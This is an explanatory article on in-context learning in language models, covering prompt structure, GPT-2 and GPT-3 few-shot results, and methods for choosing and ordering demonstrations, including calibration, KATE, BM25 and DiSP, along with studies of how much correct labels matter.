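# In-context learning and the diminishing benefit of choosing examples when instructions are detailed

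## What is in-context learning, and where did it come from?

In-context learning is the ability of a large language model to perform a task using information in its prompt, with no change to the model's weights. The prompt may describe the task, show worked examples of it, or do both. The ability drew wide attention in 2020, when OpenAI published results for GPT-3. Given a few dozen examples before the question, the model could answer trivia questions, translate, or unscramble words. Its accuracy depended on which examples were used, and researchers developed many methods for choosing them. Models have since become much better at following written instructions, and it is no longer clear that choosing examples carefully is worth the effort.

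### What a model does with a prompt

A language model assigns probabilities to text. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and for any run of tokens it computes how probable each possible next token is. Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, write the probability of a whole text as a product of such predictions:

p(s₁, …, sₙ) = p(s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁) × … × p(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

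Each factor is the probability of one token given everything before it. To produce text, a program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end and runs the model again on the longer text. The prompt is the text the program starts with. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, call this process contextual generation because the prompt is context for every token that follows.

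A model's weights are the numbers, 175 billion of them in GPT-3, that are set during training and determine the probabilities. Before 2020, people usually adapted a model to a new task by fine-tuning it. They collected thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples and trained the model further on them, which changed the weights. A prompt changes only the context of each prediction, so the same model can translate after one prompt and sort questions after another, with nothing carried over between the two.

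"Learning" is therefore a loose word for what happens. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced GPT-3, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) deliberately left open whether the model learns a new task from the prompt or recognises a pattern from its training. A Bayesian account of in-context learning later developed the second idea. Brown, Mann and colleagues used "in-context learning" broadly, for prompts with instructions, demonstrations or both, but many later authors reserve the term for prompts with demonstrations.

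### The parts of a prompt

The prompt below sorts questions into six types, according to the kind of answer each one calls for.

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Instruction | Sort each question by the type of answer it asks for: abbreviation, entity, description, human being, location or number. |
| Demonstration | Question: What is titanium? Type: description |
| Demonstration | Question: What country do the Galapagos Islands belong to? Type: location |
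| Demonstration | Question: When did CNN begin broadcasting? Type: number |
| Query | Question: What team did baseball's St. Louis Browns become? Type: |

The model receives the right-hand column as one run of text and continues it from the last "Type:". The instruction describes the task in words. A demonstration, also called an "in-context example", "exemplar" or "shot", is an input paired with its output. The query is the new input, with the output missing. *Calibrate Before Use* (2021), a study of GPT-3's errors, contains a prompt in almost this format and obtains the answer by checking how much probability the model gives to each of the six label names.

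The questions come from Li and Roth's *Experimental Data for Question Classification*, the collection used in their 2002 paper on the subject. Researchers usually call the collection TREC. The correct output for the query is "human being", because the labels in *TREC QC*, Hugging Face's copy of the collection, group teams and companies with human beings, and dates with numbers. Few people would guess this, since a baseball team could easily be considered an entity.

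A prompt writer could convey this convention in two ways. One is to include a demonstration about a group, such as a question about a company's logo with the answer "human being". None of the three demonstrations in the table conveys the convention, and three questions chosen at random might not either. The other way is to add a sentence to the instruction saying that "human being" includes teams and companies. An instruction is detailed if it states the permitted outputs, what they mean or the rules the output must follow. The instruction in the table is only partly detailed, because it lists the six labels without explaining them.

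### GPT-2 and the bare prompt

The idea that a prompt alone might specify a task became prominent with GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. The model had 1.5 billion weights and was trained on text from about 8 million web pages. Radford and colleagues observed that people often perform tasks in ordinary writing. For example, they found web pages on which a writer quotes a French sentence and then translates it into English. They speculated that a model that predicted such text well enough would have to infer the task and perform it. In their notation, a system for a single task estimates p(output | input), while a general system must estimate p(output | input, task), and the description of the task can be part of the text.

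They tested this on summaries by placing "TL;DR:" after a news article, short for "too long; didn't read" and often used online to introduce a summary. With this hint, GPT-2's first three generated sentences averaged 21.4 on ROUGE, a measure of word overlap with a reference summary. Without it, the score fell by 6.4 points. The hint clearly steered the model, but the summaries scored barely higher than three sentences picked at random from the article, which scored 21.0.

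Radford and colleagues already put demonstrations in the prompt for translation and question answering. They gave GPT-2 pairs of English and French sentences joined by an equals sign, then an English sentence followed only by an equals sign. The translations into French were slightly worse than word-for-word substitution from a dictionary. For Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, they included a few example questions and answers to show the short style of answer expected. GPT-2 got 4.1% right, and the smallest model in the series did not get above 1%.

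### GPT-3 and the few-shot prompt

Brown and colleagues built GPT-3 by keeping most of GPT-2's design and making the model more than a hundred times larger. Its context window, the longest text it could take in at once, was 2,048 tokens, twice GPT-2's and typically enough for 10 to 100 demonstrations.

The GPT-3 paper set the terms that the field still uses. In zero-shot prompting, the model gets an instruction and no demonstrations. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that this involves no learning in the traditional sense. One-shot prompting adds a single demonstration. In the GPT-3 experiments, few-shot prompting meant as many demonstrations as the context window would hold, but the term now covers any small number. Later models with far longer windows made many-shot prompting possible, with hundreds of demonstrations or more.

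Brown and colleagues thought the zero-shot setting was in some cases "unfairly hard". In their example, even a person asked for a table of world records for the 200-metre dash could not tell from the request what format to use or what to include. A demonstration would show both. A longer instruction might also make them clear, although they doubted that clarification would always be enough.

Their few-shot tests included an instruction only for some tasks. For the others, the model had to infer the task from the demonstrations alone. Srivastava, Golechha and colleagues (2024) observe in *NICE* that most later studies of how to choose demonstrations also used either no instruction or a fixed one. Such studies measure the value of good demonstrations when the demonstrations carry most of the information about the task.

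The other feature is that Brown and colleagues chose demonstrations at random, drawing a new set from the task's training data for each test question. They tuned the number of demonstrations on separate data where they could, and more was usually but not always better. The published scores therefore average over many sets of demonstrations, which hides how much performance depended on the set drawn. *Calibrate Before Use* soon showed that it could vary widely from one set to another.

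To see how the benefit of demonstrations changed with size, Brown and colleagues trained eight models, from 125 million weights up to the full 175 billion. The percentages of correct answers for the smallest and the largest include these:

| Task | Smallest model, zero-shot | Smallest model, few-shot | GPT-3, zero-shot | GPT-3, few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebQuestions (factual questions) | 1.8 | 5.5 | 14.4 | 41.5 |
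| Natural Questions (factual questions) | 0.6 | 1.7 | 14.6 | 29.9 |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 42.7 | 22.0 | 76.2 | 86.4 |

On WebQuestions, demonstrations added fewer than 4 percentage points to the smallest model's score and 27 to the largest model's. The relative gains were similar, as both models roughly tripled their scores, and on Natural Questions the smallest model improved by the larger factor. Brown and colleagues were suitably careful in writing that the widening gap "perhaps" meant that larger models were better at learning from the prompt.

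LAMBADA is stronger evidence, because the demonstrations harmed the small model and helped the large one. It also gives a rare view of what the demonstrations contributed. The task is to supply the last word of a passage, but nothing in the passage indicates that only one word is missing. GPT-2's wrong answers were mostly reasonable continuations that did not end the sentence. Brown and colleagues rewrote the passages as fill-in-the-blank exercises, each followed by the missing word, so the demonstrations showed that the answer was one word long. A single demonstration was not enough, and GPT-3 scored 72.5% with it, below its zero-shot score. The zero-shot prompts did not use the blank, however, so the comparison mixes the effect of the demonstrations with that of the new format.

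Demonstrations helped much less on other tasks. On CoQA, which tests reading comprehension through a conversation, GPT-3 scored 81.5 with no demonstrations and 85.0 with several. Brown and colleagues suggested that demonstrations helped so much on WebQuestions because its questions, or the style of its answers, were unfamiliar to the model. If so, the demonstrations partly made up for a poor description of what the test required.

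That cannot be the whole explanation, because GPT-3 also improved on tasks that its training text was unlikely to contain. One task was to recover a word after random punctuation or spaces had been inserted between its letters. GPT-3 recovered 8% of words with no demonstrations, 45% with one and 67% with a hundred. Brown and colleagues took this as a sign that the model was learning the task from the prompt, though they could not rule out that something similar had appeared in training. When the words were spelled backwards, GPT-3 recovered no more than 0.5% of them with any number of demonstrations.

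### How the instruction came to count for more

GPT-3 was a base model, meaning it was trained only to predict text. Such a model continues a prompt in whatever way its training text makes likely, which may not be what the user wanted. When Brown and colleagues gave GPT-3 the opening sentence of a news story, it often continued with replies, as if the sentence were a tweet. They solved the problem by putting three earlier news articles in the prompt as demonstrations. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes in-context learning as a form of pattern completion, and a base model needs the prompt to contain the pattern.

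Instruction tuning changed this by training models further to follow instructions given in words, so a user could ask for a news article and expect to get one. Unlike a prompt, this training alters the model's weights, and it is done once for all later tasks. Google trained FLAN (2021) on dozens of existing datasets rephrased as instructions. OpenAI trained InstructGPT (2022) on answers that people had written and on their rankings of the model's own outputs. According to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, training on human preferences of this kind particularly strengthens zero-shot performance.

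Some models could respond to instructions without instruction tuning. GPT-2 had responded to "TL;DR:", and when Srivastava and colleagues gave the base model Llama-2-13B more detailed instructions for sorting the TREC questions, its performance also improved somewhat. But after instruction tuning, a typical prompt contained both an instruction and demonstrations, and models could rely much more on the instruction.

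Something similar happened with reasoning. A chain of thought is a set of intermediate steps written out before the final answer. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021, since revised) describes how researchers first obtained one in 2022 by giving models demonstrations, each with a question, the reasoning and the answer. Models that had given poor answers to mathematical and commonsense problems did much better when the prompt contained these worked solutions. Other researchers then got a good part of this improvement without any demonstrations, by putting the sentence "Let's think step by step" before the answer.

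Reasoning models don't need even the prompt "Let's think step by step", because their training leads them to produce a long chain of thought unprompted. OpenAI's o1, from 2024, was the first to become widely known. Demonstrations for these models no longer have to show that a problem calls for intermediate steps, but they may still show things the instruction leaves out, such as the convention that a baseball team counts as a human being.

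Choosing demonstrations well takes effort. Example selection starts from a candidate pool of labelled data. For TREC, Srivastava and colleagues had a pool of about 5,900 questions, which gives some 34 billion possible sets of three, ignoring order. Many selection methods also choose again for every query. A sentence explaining what each label means takes a minute to write and can be reused for every query. Once the instruction says what the task is, does choosing the demonstrations still help, or will random ones do?

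## How were examples chosen for GPT-3-era models, and how much did it help?

GPT-3 was so sensitive to its demonstrations that random ones were often not good enough. In 2021, researchers found that just reordering a few demonstrations could take some versions of the model from chance accuracy to near the best published accuracy. Others showed that GPT-3 usually did better with demonstrations that resembled the query. Many selection methods followed. Some beat random selection by tens of percentage points, and a few did worse. Nearly all were tested in prompts with a short instruction or none.

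### How unstable the results were

In one experiment, *Calibrate Before Use* tested a version of GPT-3 with 2.7 billion weights on SST-2, a collection of sentences from film reviews that a model must label positive or negative. The researchers drew ten random sets of four demonstrations and tried each set in all 24 possible orders. Changing only the order could move accuracy from 54.3%, little better than guessing, to 93.4%. Order could matter as much as the choice of demonstrations. In one prompt with two demonstrations, the model scored 88.5% when a negative review of a Disney sequel came before a positive review of an independent film, and 51.3% when the two were swapped.

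Accuracy still varied widely with 16 demonstrations, and adding a demonstration sometimes lowered accuracy. On DBPedia, where the task is to sort encyclopedia entries into 14 topics, the same model scored 36.0% with no demonstrations and 25.9% with one.

The researchers traced much of this to biases towards particular answers:

- GPT-3 favoured labels that were frequent in the prompt. With a single demonstration it often just repeated that demonstration's label, which explains the drop on DBPedia.
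- It favoured labels near the end of the prompt. After three positive reviews and then a negative one, it labelled nearly 90% of new reviews negative.
- It favoured words that were common in its training text. On DBPedia it answered "book" 11 times as often as "artist", although the two topics were equally common.

The first two biases also appeared when the model had to complete facts, such as where a person was born. Given four demonstrations, it repeated one of their answers 50.2% of the time, although one of those answers was correct only 24.7% of the time.

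A biased model can rank reviews well but still mislabel many of them because the cut-off between positive and negative is in the wrong place. With one SST-2 prompt, GPT-3 gave many negative reviews a probability above 50% of being positive, and so mislabelled them. Accuracy rose to 94% when the researchers counted a review as positive only if its probability was at least 68%.

Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, studied example order on eleven classification datasets and six models, from the smallest GPT-2 to the full GPT-3. Using four SST-2 demonstrations, two positive and two negative, they found no pattern in the successful orders that held across models. One order scored 88.7% on the largest GPT-2 and 51.6% on the next size down. When they ranked all 24 orders by accuracy, the rankings for the 2.7-billion-weight GPT-3 and the full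 GPT-3 had a correlation of 0.05. The sequence of labels did not predict success across models either, so a general bias toward the last label cannot fully explain the effect of order. *Order Matters* (2025), a later study that separates the effect of order from that of selection, also stresses how hard it is to find an order that works universally.

### Calibration and the choice of order

If the trouble is a misplaced cut-off, one can correct it without changing the demonstrations. The method in *Calibrate Before Use*, contextual calibration, measures the bias by putting a meaningless query such as "N/A" after the demonstrations. An unbiased model would give each label the same probability. In the researchers' example, with one negative and one positive demonstration, GPT-3 gave "N/A" a 61.8% probability of being positive and so 38.2% of being negative. Calibration divides the probability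 of each label for a real query by its probability for the meaningless one, and picks the label with the largest result:

score(label) = p(label | query) / p(label | "N/A")

Suppose the model gives a real review a 60% probability of being positive. Without calibration, the answer is "positive". Calibration divides each label's probability by the probability the model gives that label on a meaningless input. Positive then scores 0.60 / 0.618 = 0.97 and negative scores 0.40 / 0.382 = 1.05, so the answer becomes "negative". This in effect raises the cut-off for "positive" from 50% to 61.8%. The researchers averaged the probabilities from three meaningless inputs, and the method needs no extra labelled data.

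They tested it on five random sets of demonstrations per task. On AG News, which has four news topics, the full GPT-3 averaged 61.0% accuracy with four random demonstrations and 85.9% after calibration. The standard deviation across the five sets fell from 10.9 points to 1.3. On TREC, the question-sorting task from the previous section, accuracy rose from 60.2% to 69.7%, and the standard deviation fell from 7.6 to 1.4. Accuracy on SST-2 rose by less than a point, since the full GPT-3 already scored 93.6% there.

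On AG News, calibration added 25 points without any selection of examples. This suggests that, on some tasks, good sets of demonstrations did better than others in large part because they happened not to bias the model.

Lu and colleagues found that calibration raised accuracy considerably on the largest GPT-2, but results still varied a lot with the order of the examples. *Prototypical Calibration for Few-shot Learning of Language Models* (2022), which proposes a different correction, reports that contextual calibration had mixed effects on the open model BLOOM. With eight demonstrations, calibration raised the score on one dataset from 75.4 to 81.9 but lowered it on another from 78.6 to 75.8.

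Lu and colleagues instead looked for better orders. They noticed that most bad orders led the model to give nearly every input the same label, so they searched for orders that produced a balanced mix. Their method has the model write its own unlabelled test inputs in the style of the demonstrations. It then tries every order on these inputs and computes the entropy of the predicted labels:

entropy = −Σ p(label) × log p(label)

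Here p(label) is the share of inputs that received the label. With two labels and logarithms to base 2, an even split has an entropy of 1, and a 90/10 split has an entropy of 0.47. The method keeps the four orders with the highest entropy. It doesn't check whether the answers are correct, so it too needs no further labelled data.

Lu and colleagues report an average relative improvement of 13% over all their models and datasets, but most of that came from the smaller models. Compared with ordinary orders, the selected ones raised the average score over the eleven datasets from 61.8 to 69.4 for the largest GPT-2 and from 80.6 to 81.7 for the full GPT-3. Even GPT-3's best four orders, picked with hindsight, averaged only 84.2. They tried fewer sets and orders on GPT-3 because of the cost, so its figures are rougher, but order clearly mattered less for the largest model. It still mattered on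 some tasks, such as Subj, which separates subjective from objective sentences. There the selected orders raised GPT-3's score from 71.2 to 76.3.

### Choosing the nearest neighbours

Reordering and calibration improve results with the demonstrations already in the prompt. In *What Makes Good In-Context Examples for GPT-3?*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021) tried to choose better demonstrations. They first drew five random sets for SST-2, and GPT-3 scored 94.6%, 95.0%, 95.8%, 93.9% and 86.9%. Four of the sets did about equally well, so on this task a selection method could help mainly by avoiding a bad set.

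Their method, KATE, chooses new demonstrations for every query. It relies on a sentence encoder, a smaller language model that turns a text into a list of numbers called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings tend to get similar embeddings. KATE works in four steps:

1. Compute an embedding for every input in the candidate pool, once.
2. Compute an embedding for the query.
3. Rank the candidates by how close their embeddings are to the query's.
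4. Put the closest k candidates in the prompt, with their outputs, followed by the query.

A common measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings a and b:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of matching numbers, and |a| is the length of a. Identical directions give 1 and perpendicular ones give 0. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers or more, but two are enough to show the calculation. Suppose an encoder gives the query "What team did baseball's St. Louis Browns become?" the embedding (4, 3), which has length 5. The pool contains three questions, whose embeddings also have length 5:

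| Candidate | Embedding | Cosine similarity to the query |
|---|---|---|
| A question about a company's logo (human being) | (3, 4) | (4×3 + 3×4) / 25 = 0.96 |
| What country do the Galapagos Islands belong to? (location) | (0, 5) | (4×0 + 3×5) / 25 = 0.60 |
| What is titanium? (description) | (−3, 4) | (4×(−3) + 3×4) / 25 = 0 |

With k = 1, KATE would choose the question about the logo. That question is the useful one because it shows that organisations count as human beings in TREC. This convention isn't built into the method, but KATE tends to find candidates of the same kind as the query, and their labels show how the dataset treats that kind.

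To check that closeness mattered, Liu and colleagues took 100 queries from Natural Questions and gave GPT-3 either the ten closest or the ten farthest candidates as examples. It answered 46% correctly with the closest and 31% with the farthest. Answers were scored by exact match, so they had to be identical to an accepted answer apart from details such as articles and punctuation. The farthest candidates are a weak comparison because nobody would choose them on purpose.

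The main tests used random selection as the baseline. For IMDB, a set of longer film reviews, the demonstrations came from SST-2, to simulate having labels only for a related dataset. The ToTTo task is to describe selected table cells in a sentence, scored by BLEU, which measures word overlap with human descriptions. The other three tasks are answering factual questions, scored by exact match. The encoder was RoBERTa, either unmodified or further trained on another task.

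| Task | Demonstrations | Random selection | KATE, plain encoder | KATE, best further-trained encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 3 | 87.95 | 91.99 | 93.43 |
| ToTTo | 2 | 28.4 | 40.3 | 39.1 |
| Natural Questions | 64 | 28.6 | 40.0 | 41.6 |
| WebQuestions | 64 | 41.0 | 47.7 | 50.6 |
| TriviaQA | 10 | 59.2 | 57.5 | 62.4 |

The gain on IMDB is modest. Random selection had a standard deviation of 2.74 points there, so a lucky random set could have matched the plain encoder's 91.99. The 93.43 came from an encoder already trained to label SST-2 reviews. A simple vote among the labels of that encoder's nearest neighbours, without GPT-3, scored 92.46, so GPT-3 added only about a point.

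On factual questions, some nearest neighbours helped by showing GPT-3 how to interpret the question. When asked where the Dewey decimal system came from, GPT-3 answered "the library of Congress" with random demonstrations. KATE instead selected questions about the origins of other things, such as where the name "Jack Russell" came from, with the answer "Reverend John Russell". With these demonstrations, GPT-3 gave the expected answer, Melvil Dewey.

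Other retrieved examples practically contained the answer. For a question about which garden the Mughal Gardens of Rashtrapati Bhavan are modelled on, KATE retrieved a rewording of the same question, with the answer "The Persian style of architecture". Copying the nearest neighbour's answer, without using a language model, was right for 24.0% of Natural Questions. Part of KATE's gain there therefore came from retrieving facts that no description of the task could have supplied. This may also be why KATE improved as Liu and colleagues enlarged the pool from 1,000 to 70,000 questions, while random selection hardly changed.

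The order of the examples had little effect in Liu and colleagues' experiments. Five orders of the same neighbours scored between 41.6 and 42.8 on Natural Questions. Lu and colleagues noted that they had found the opposite, but the two studies differed in many ways. Liu and colleagues used 64 demonstrations, all similar to the query, and the answers were names and phrases, so there was no small set of labels for the model to be biased towards.

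### Keywords, trained retrievers and varied sets

BM25, a standard formula that search engines use to rank documents, finds similar text with less computation because it needs no encoder. It scores each candidate by the words it shares with the query. Rare words count more than common ones, so "baseball" adds far more to the score than "what". Each repetition of a word adds less, and the formula lowers the scores of long texts somewhat because they contain more words that could match. However, BM25 can't match different words with similar meanings, such as "club" and "team".

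*Easier to Judge than to Find* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared BM25 with random selection on five classification tasks, TREC, SST-2, AG News, SST-5 and MNLI. SST-5 involves sorting reviews into five grades, and MNLI involves deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. BM25 raised average accuracy from 73.3% to 74.8% with Llama 3 8B and from 77.8% to 80.5% with Qwen 2.5 7B. With Llama, BM25 raised accuracy most on SST-5, by 5.7 points, and was slightly worse than random selection on SST-2 and MNLI.

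Examples similar to the question may not be the ones that help the model most, so in 2022 Ohad Rubin, Jonathan Herzig and Jonathan Berant trained a retriever on a language model's own scores. They gave the language model one candidate demonstration followed by a training question with a known answer. The candidate's score was the probability that the model assigned to the correct answer. They then trained an encoder to place high-scoring candidates close to the question and low-scoring ones far from it. For a new query, the retriever picks the nearest candidates, as KATE does, but these are now the candidates predicted to help the model most.

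Many later methods also learn from a model's feedback, which takes a lot of computation and has an uncertain benefit. Wang and colleagues tested three of them, Uprise, Se² and SeDPO, which averaged 73.6%, 72.1% and 71.5% with Llama. Random selection scored 73.3%, higher than two of the three. With Qwen, all three beat random selection, but BM25 had a higher average than any of them on both models. Wang and colleagues were promoting a rival method and may not have got the best results from the older ones, but they had no obvious reason to favour BM25.

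All these methods can fill a prompt with near-copies of one another. If the pool contains the same question twice, a ranking by similarity puts both copies side by side, and the second adds almost nothing. Some methods therefore score whole sets of demonstrations. A determinantal point process, which Jiacheng Ye and colleagues applied to demonstrations in 2023, is a way of drawing sets that favours variety. The probability of a set is proportional to the determinant of the table of similarities between its members. For two candidates with similarity s, the determinant is

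1 × 1 − s × s = 1 − s²

Two copies of the same question have s = 1 and a determinant of 0, so the method never chooses both. In the small pool above, the questions about the logo and the Galapagos Islands have a similarity of 0.8 and a determinant of 0.36. Those about the logo and titanium have a similarity of 0.28 and a determinant of 0.92, so they are the better pair if only variety matters. A method also has to weigh each candidate's relevance to the query, or it would fill the prompt with varied but useless demonstrations.

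Coverage methods aim to choose demonstrations that together contain everything needed to answer the query. Shivanshu Gupta and colleagues (2023) scored each demonstration by finding the most similar token in it for each token of the query, then averaging these similarities. A demonstration scores well if it matches all parts of the query and not only its general topic. Itay Levy and colleagues (2023) chose demonstrations that cover different parts of the answer's structure. Coverage makes most sense for tasks whose answers combine several parts, such as writing database commands. When the answer is a single label, one well-matched demonstration may be enough.

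### Selection methods in 2026

Researchers are still developing selection methods. Wang and colleagues proposed DiSP, which draws sets at random, with one demonstration per label, instead of searching for the best set. A small trained model estimates whether each set is likely to produce a correct answer, and the first set to pass goes into the prompt.

To train the judge, Wang and colleagues tried 20 random sets on each training question and recorded how often the language model was right. They also trained a model to predict from the query alone how difficult it would be, and allowed more draws for difficult queries. If a fraction r of random sets leads to a correct answer, the chance that K draws include at least one such set is

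1 − (1 − r)ᴷ

If a model answers a query correctly with only one in ten random sets of examples, 30 random sets have a 96% chance of including at least one that works, but the judge still has to identify it.

DiSP averaged 77.6% with Llama 3 8B, against 73.3% for random selection and 66.4% for no demonstrations. With Qwen 2.5 7B, the figures were 82.9%, 77.8% and 69.8%. On both models, adding random demonstrations raised the average more than replacing them with DiSP's selections did.

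Wang and colleagues also ran 1,000 random sets on each test query, which shows how many queries depend on the choice at all. These are the results for Llama:

| Task | At least 75% of random sets succeed | 10% to 75% succeed | Fewer than 10% succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 94.0% of queries | 0.7% | 5.3% |
| AG News | 81.5% | 6.6% | 11.9% |
| TREC | 64.4% | 28.1% | 7.4% |
| MNLI | 62.9% | 11.2% | 25.8% |
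| SST-5 | 43.7% | 17.9% | 38.4% |

Selection can help most with the queries in the middle column, for which good example sets are neither common nor very rare. Almost no SST-2 queries fall in that column, compared with more than a quarter of TREC queries. DiSP beat random selection by half a point on SST-2 and by 5.4 points on TREC.

Wang and Jia (2026), in *Meta-Sel*, report much larger gains on a different kind of task. They sorted customers' requests by intent, with between 54 and 150 possible intents and only five demonstrations. Their method predicts whether a candidate has the same label as the query. The prediction rests on the two texts' relative lengths and on their TF-IDF similarity, a cosine similarity between lists of word counts in which rare words carry more weight. They tested it on 1,000 queries per dataset, chosen to be hard to classify. Accuracy on two of the datasets was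 as follows:

| Model | BANKING77, random | BANKING77, Meta-Sel | CLINC150, random | CLINC150, Meta-Sel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2.1 | 81.1 | 8.0 | 48.4 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 54.0 | 80.0 | 66.2 | 79.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 60.6 | 90.1 | 67.6 | 83.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 67.3 | 87.9 | 77.4 | 82.1 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 83.9 | 92.3 | 91.6 | 84.6 |

The number of labels explains much of this. BANKING77 has 77 intents, so if they are about equally common, five random demonstrations include the right one around 6% of the time. A weak model that mostly copies a label from the prompt will nearly always be wrong. Requests similar to the one being classified often share its intent, so using them as demonstrations often puts the right label in the prompt. Choosing varied demonstrations helped much less. On BANKING77, a method that did this averaged 60.5% across the five models, compared with 53.6% for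 random selection and 86.3% for Meta-Sel.

Selection helped the strongest model least, and on CLINC150 it lowered GPT-OSS 20B's score by 7 points. Wang and Jia suggest that the model could already classify the requests, and that similar requests with different intents caused it to make mistakes. For example, "set a reminder" and "set a timer" look alike but have different labels.

The exact size of the gains is uncertain because another of Wang and Jia's baselines, "ICL", also uses random demonstrations and sometimes scores far higher. With Qwen3 8B on CLINC150, it reached 85.4%, better than Meta-Sel. The trained predictor also contributed little. In a smaller test on BANKING77 with the same model, ranking by TF-IDF similarity alone scored 91.9%, compared with 92.3% for the full method.

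In November 2026, Song, Li and Xu tried to improve on nearest neighbours in *Can Jev Improve Demonstration Retrieval for In-Context Learning?* Jev is a recent type of model that assigns probabilities to a given set of options. Song and colleagues used Jev models to estimate whether each of a query's nearest neighbours would be a useful demonstration, then trained a small network to imitate the estimates. On the five tasks that Wang and colleagues had used, the better version of the method beat plain nearest neighbours by about 4 points on models with 1 to 2 billion weights and by 1 to 2 points on four stronger models. With Qwen3.8-Flash, average accuracy rose from 85.6% to 86.6%.

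Song and colleagues did not test random selection, so their results do not show how much choosing nearest neighbours still helps. They did test DiSP, restricted to a pool of 20 candidates, and on Llama 3.1 8B it scored 76.1%, compared with 78.5% for plain nearest neighbours. The ranking of selection methods evidently depends a good deal on the set-up, and each new method tends to score best in tests run by the people who proposed it.

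### What the instructions contained

These studies varied the demonstrations and kept the instruction short, if they had one at all:

| Study | Instruction in the prompt |
|---|---|
| *Calibrate Before Use* | One sentence naming the labels for TREC and DBPedia; none for SST-2 and AG News |
| Lu and colleagues | None; only field names such as "Question:" and "Type:" |
| Liu and colleagues | None |
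| Wang and colleagues | A fixed instruction naming the labels, repeated before every demonstration and the query |
| Wang and Jia | One fixed sentence and a list of all the intents |
| Song and colleagues | The task, a list of the labels and a rule to output exactly one of them |

Naming the labels in the prompt was not enough to make GPT-3's accuracy stable. In *Calibrate Before Use*, the TREC prompt named all six question types, but accuracy with four demonstrations still had a standard deviation of 7.6 points. GPT-3 was a base model, so this result is weak evidence of how instruction-tuned models would respond to a better prompt.

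The later studies used newer models and always listed the labels, but none of the instructions explained what the labels meant. These experiments therefore cannot show whether choosing examples would still have helped on TREC if the instruction had explained, for example, that a baseball team counts as a human being.

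## What does a model learn from the examples in its prompt?

Demonstrations can help a model even when their labels are wrong. In 2022, researchers found that giving demonstrations random labels often lowered scores by only a few points, so the demonstrations seemed mainly to show the model which task to perform. Others soon found that wrong labels lowered scores sharply on some tasks, and that some models would follow the demonstrations even when every label was reversed. Models now seem to use demonstrations both to identify tasks they can already do and to learn new rules. An instruction could probably identify a task just as well, but a new rule may be harder to put into words.

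### What a demonstration can convey

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, distinguish four things that demonstrations can convey. In the TREC question-sorting prompt, they would be these:

| What demonstrations convey | Example from TREC | How an instruction could state it |
|---|---|---|
| The rule linking inputs to outputs | A question about a company's logo has the label "human being" | "Human being" includes teams and companies. |
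| The set of labels | "Location" and "number" are possible answers | Choose one of these six labels. |
| The kind of input | The inputs are short factual questions | You will see short factual questions. |
| The format | "Type:" and a single label come after each question | Answer with the label only. |

A written instruction can convey the labels and the format well. It can list all six labels, while three demonstrations show at most three. It can also easily summarise the kind of input, although real questions show details of length and vocabulary that a summary leaves out.

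The rule can be much harder to state. One sentence is enough to explain how to classify teams and companies, but the people who labelled TREC made many other decisions, and a prompt writer may not know them all. For some tasks, such as predicting which jokes a particular person will find funny, nobody could write the rule down.

### Random labels

Min and colleagues tested how much the rule mattered by keeping the demonstrations' inputs but giving each input a label drawn at random from the permitted labels. They tested six language models, the smallest with 774 million weights and the largest GPT-3, on 16 classification and 10 multiple-choice datasets. The standard prompt had 16 randomly selected demonstrations in a minimal format.

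They obtained each model's answers in two ways. The direct method picks the label that is most probable after the query. The channel method turns this round and picks the label that makes the text of the query most probable:

direct: the label with the highest p(label | demonstrations, query)

channel: the label with the highest p(query | demonstrations, label)

Random labels lowered the average score by no more than 5 points with nearly every model and method. The average loss was 2.6 points on classification and 1.7 on multiple choice. Even when every label was wrong, GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, kept 97% of its improvement on multiple-choice tasks, though it lost nearly 10 points on classification.

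Other changes to the demonstrations often did more harm. Min and colleagues tested these on GPT-J and on MetaICL, a version of GPT-2 with further training on tasks presented through demonstrations:

- They replaced the inputs with unrelated sentences. This cost 3 to 16 points in three of the four combinations of model and method.
- They replaced the labels with random English words. This cost 5 to 16 points with the direct method and at most 2 with the channel method, which does not have to produce the label.
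- They removed the pairing, leaving only a list of inputs or a list of labels. The results were close to those with no demonstrations, or worse.

Min and colleagues inferred that the models could already perform these tasks and used the demonstrations mainly to learn about the labels, inputs and format. They suggested that instructions and demonstrations have largely the same role of bringing out an ability the model already has. If so, a good instruction should make demonstrations much less important.

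The experiment had limits as a test of the rule. Some random labels are correct by chance, about half of them when there are two possible labels. With the direct method, several models did little better than guessing on many classification datasets even when the labels were correct, so wrong labels could not lower their scores much. The averages also include some large losses, such as nearly 14 points for GPT-J on a collection of financial sentences. The two largest models, including GPT-3, were run on only six of the 26 tests because of the cost.

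### When correct labels matter

Yoo, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Ground-Truth Labels Matter*, replied within months. They tested GPT-J and the 20-billion-weight GPT-NeoX on 17 classification datasets, varied the percentage of demonstrations with correct labels, and fitted a straight line to the results:

accuracy = a + b × (percentage of correct labels)

The slope b, which they call sensitivity, is the accuracy lost for each percentage point of labels made wrong. It averaged 0.309 in their main set-up, so going from all correct labels to all wrong ones would lower accuracy by about 31 points. At that rate, random labels in a task with two labels would lower it by about 15 points, far more than the 2.6 that Min and colleagues had reported for classification.

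Sensitivity varied greatly between tasks, from slightly negative on some to 0.815 on a hate-speech dataset, where GPT-J's accuracy could differ by as much as 80 points between correct and entirely wrong labels. Yoo and colleagues also saw large effects on TREC. Where sensitivity was low, the model was usually doing little better than chance, so low sensitivity is weak evidence of how models perform a task successfully.

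The choice of method explains some of the disagreement. Sensitivity was lower with the channel method, which Min and colleagues used for many of their results. It also fell when Yoo and colleagues applied contextual calibration to correct biased label probabilities, and when the prompt had a longer task description.

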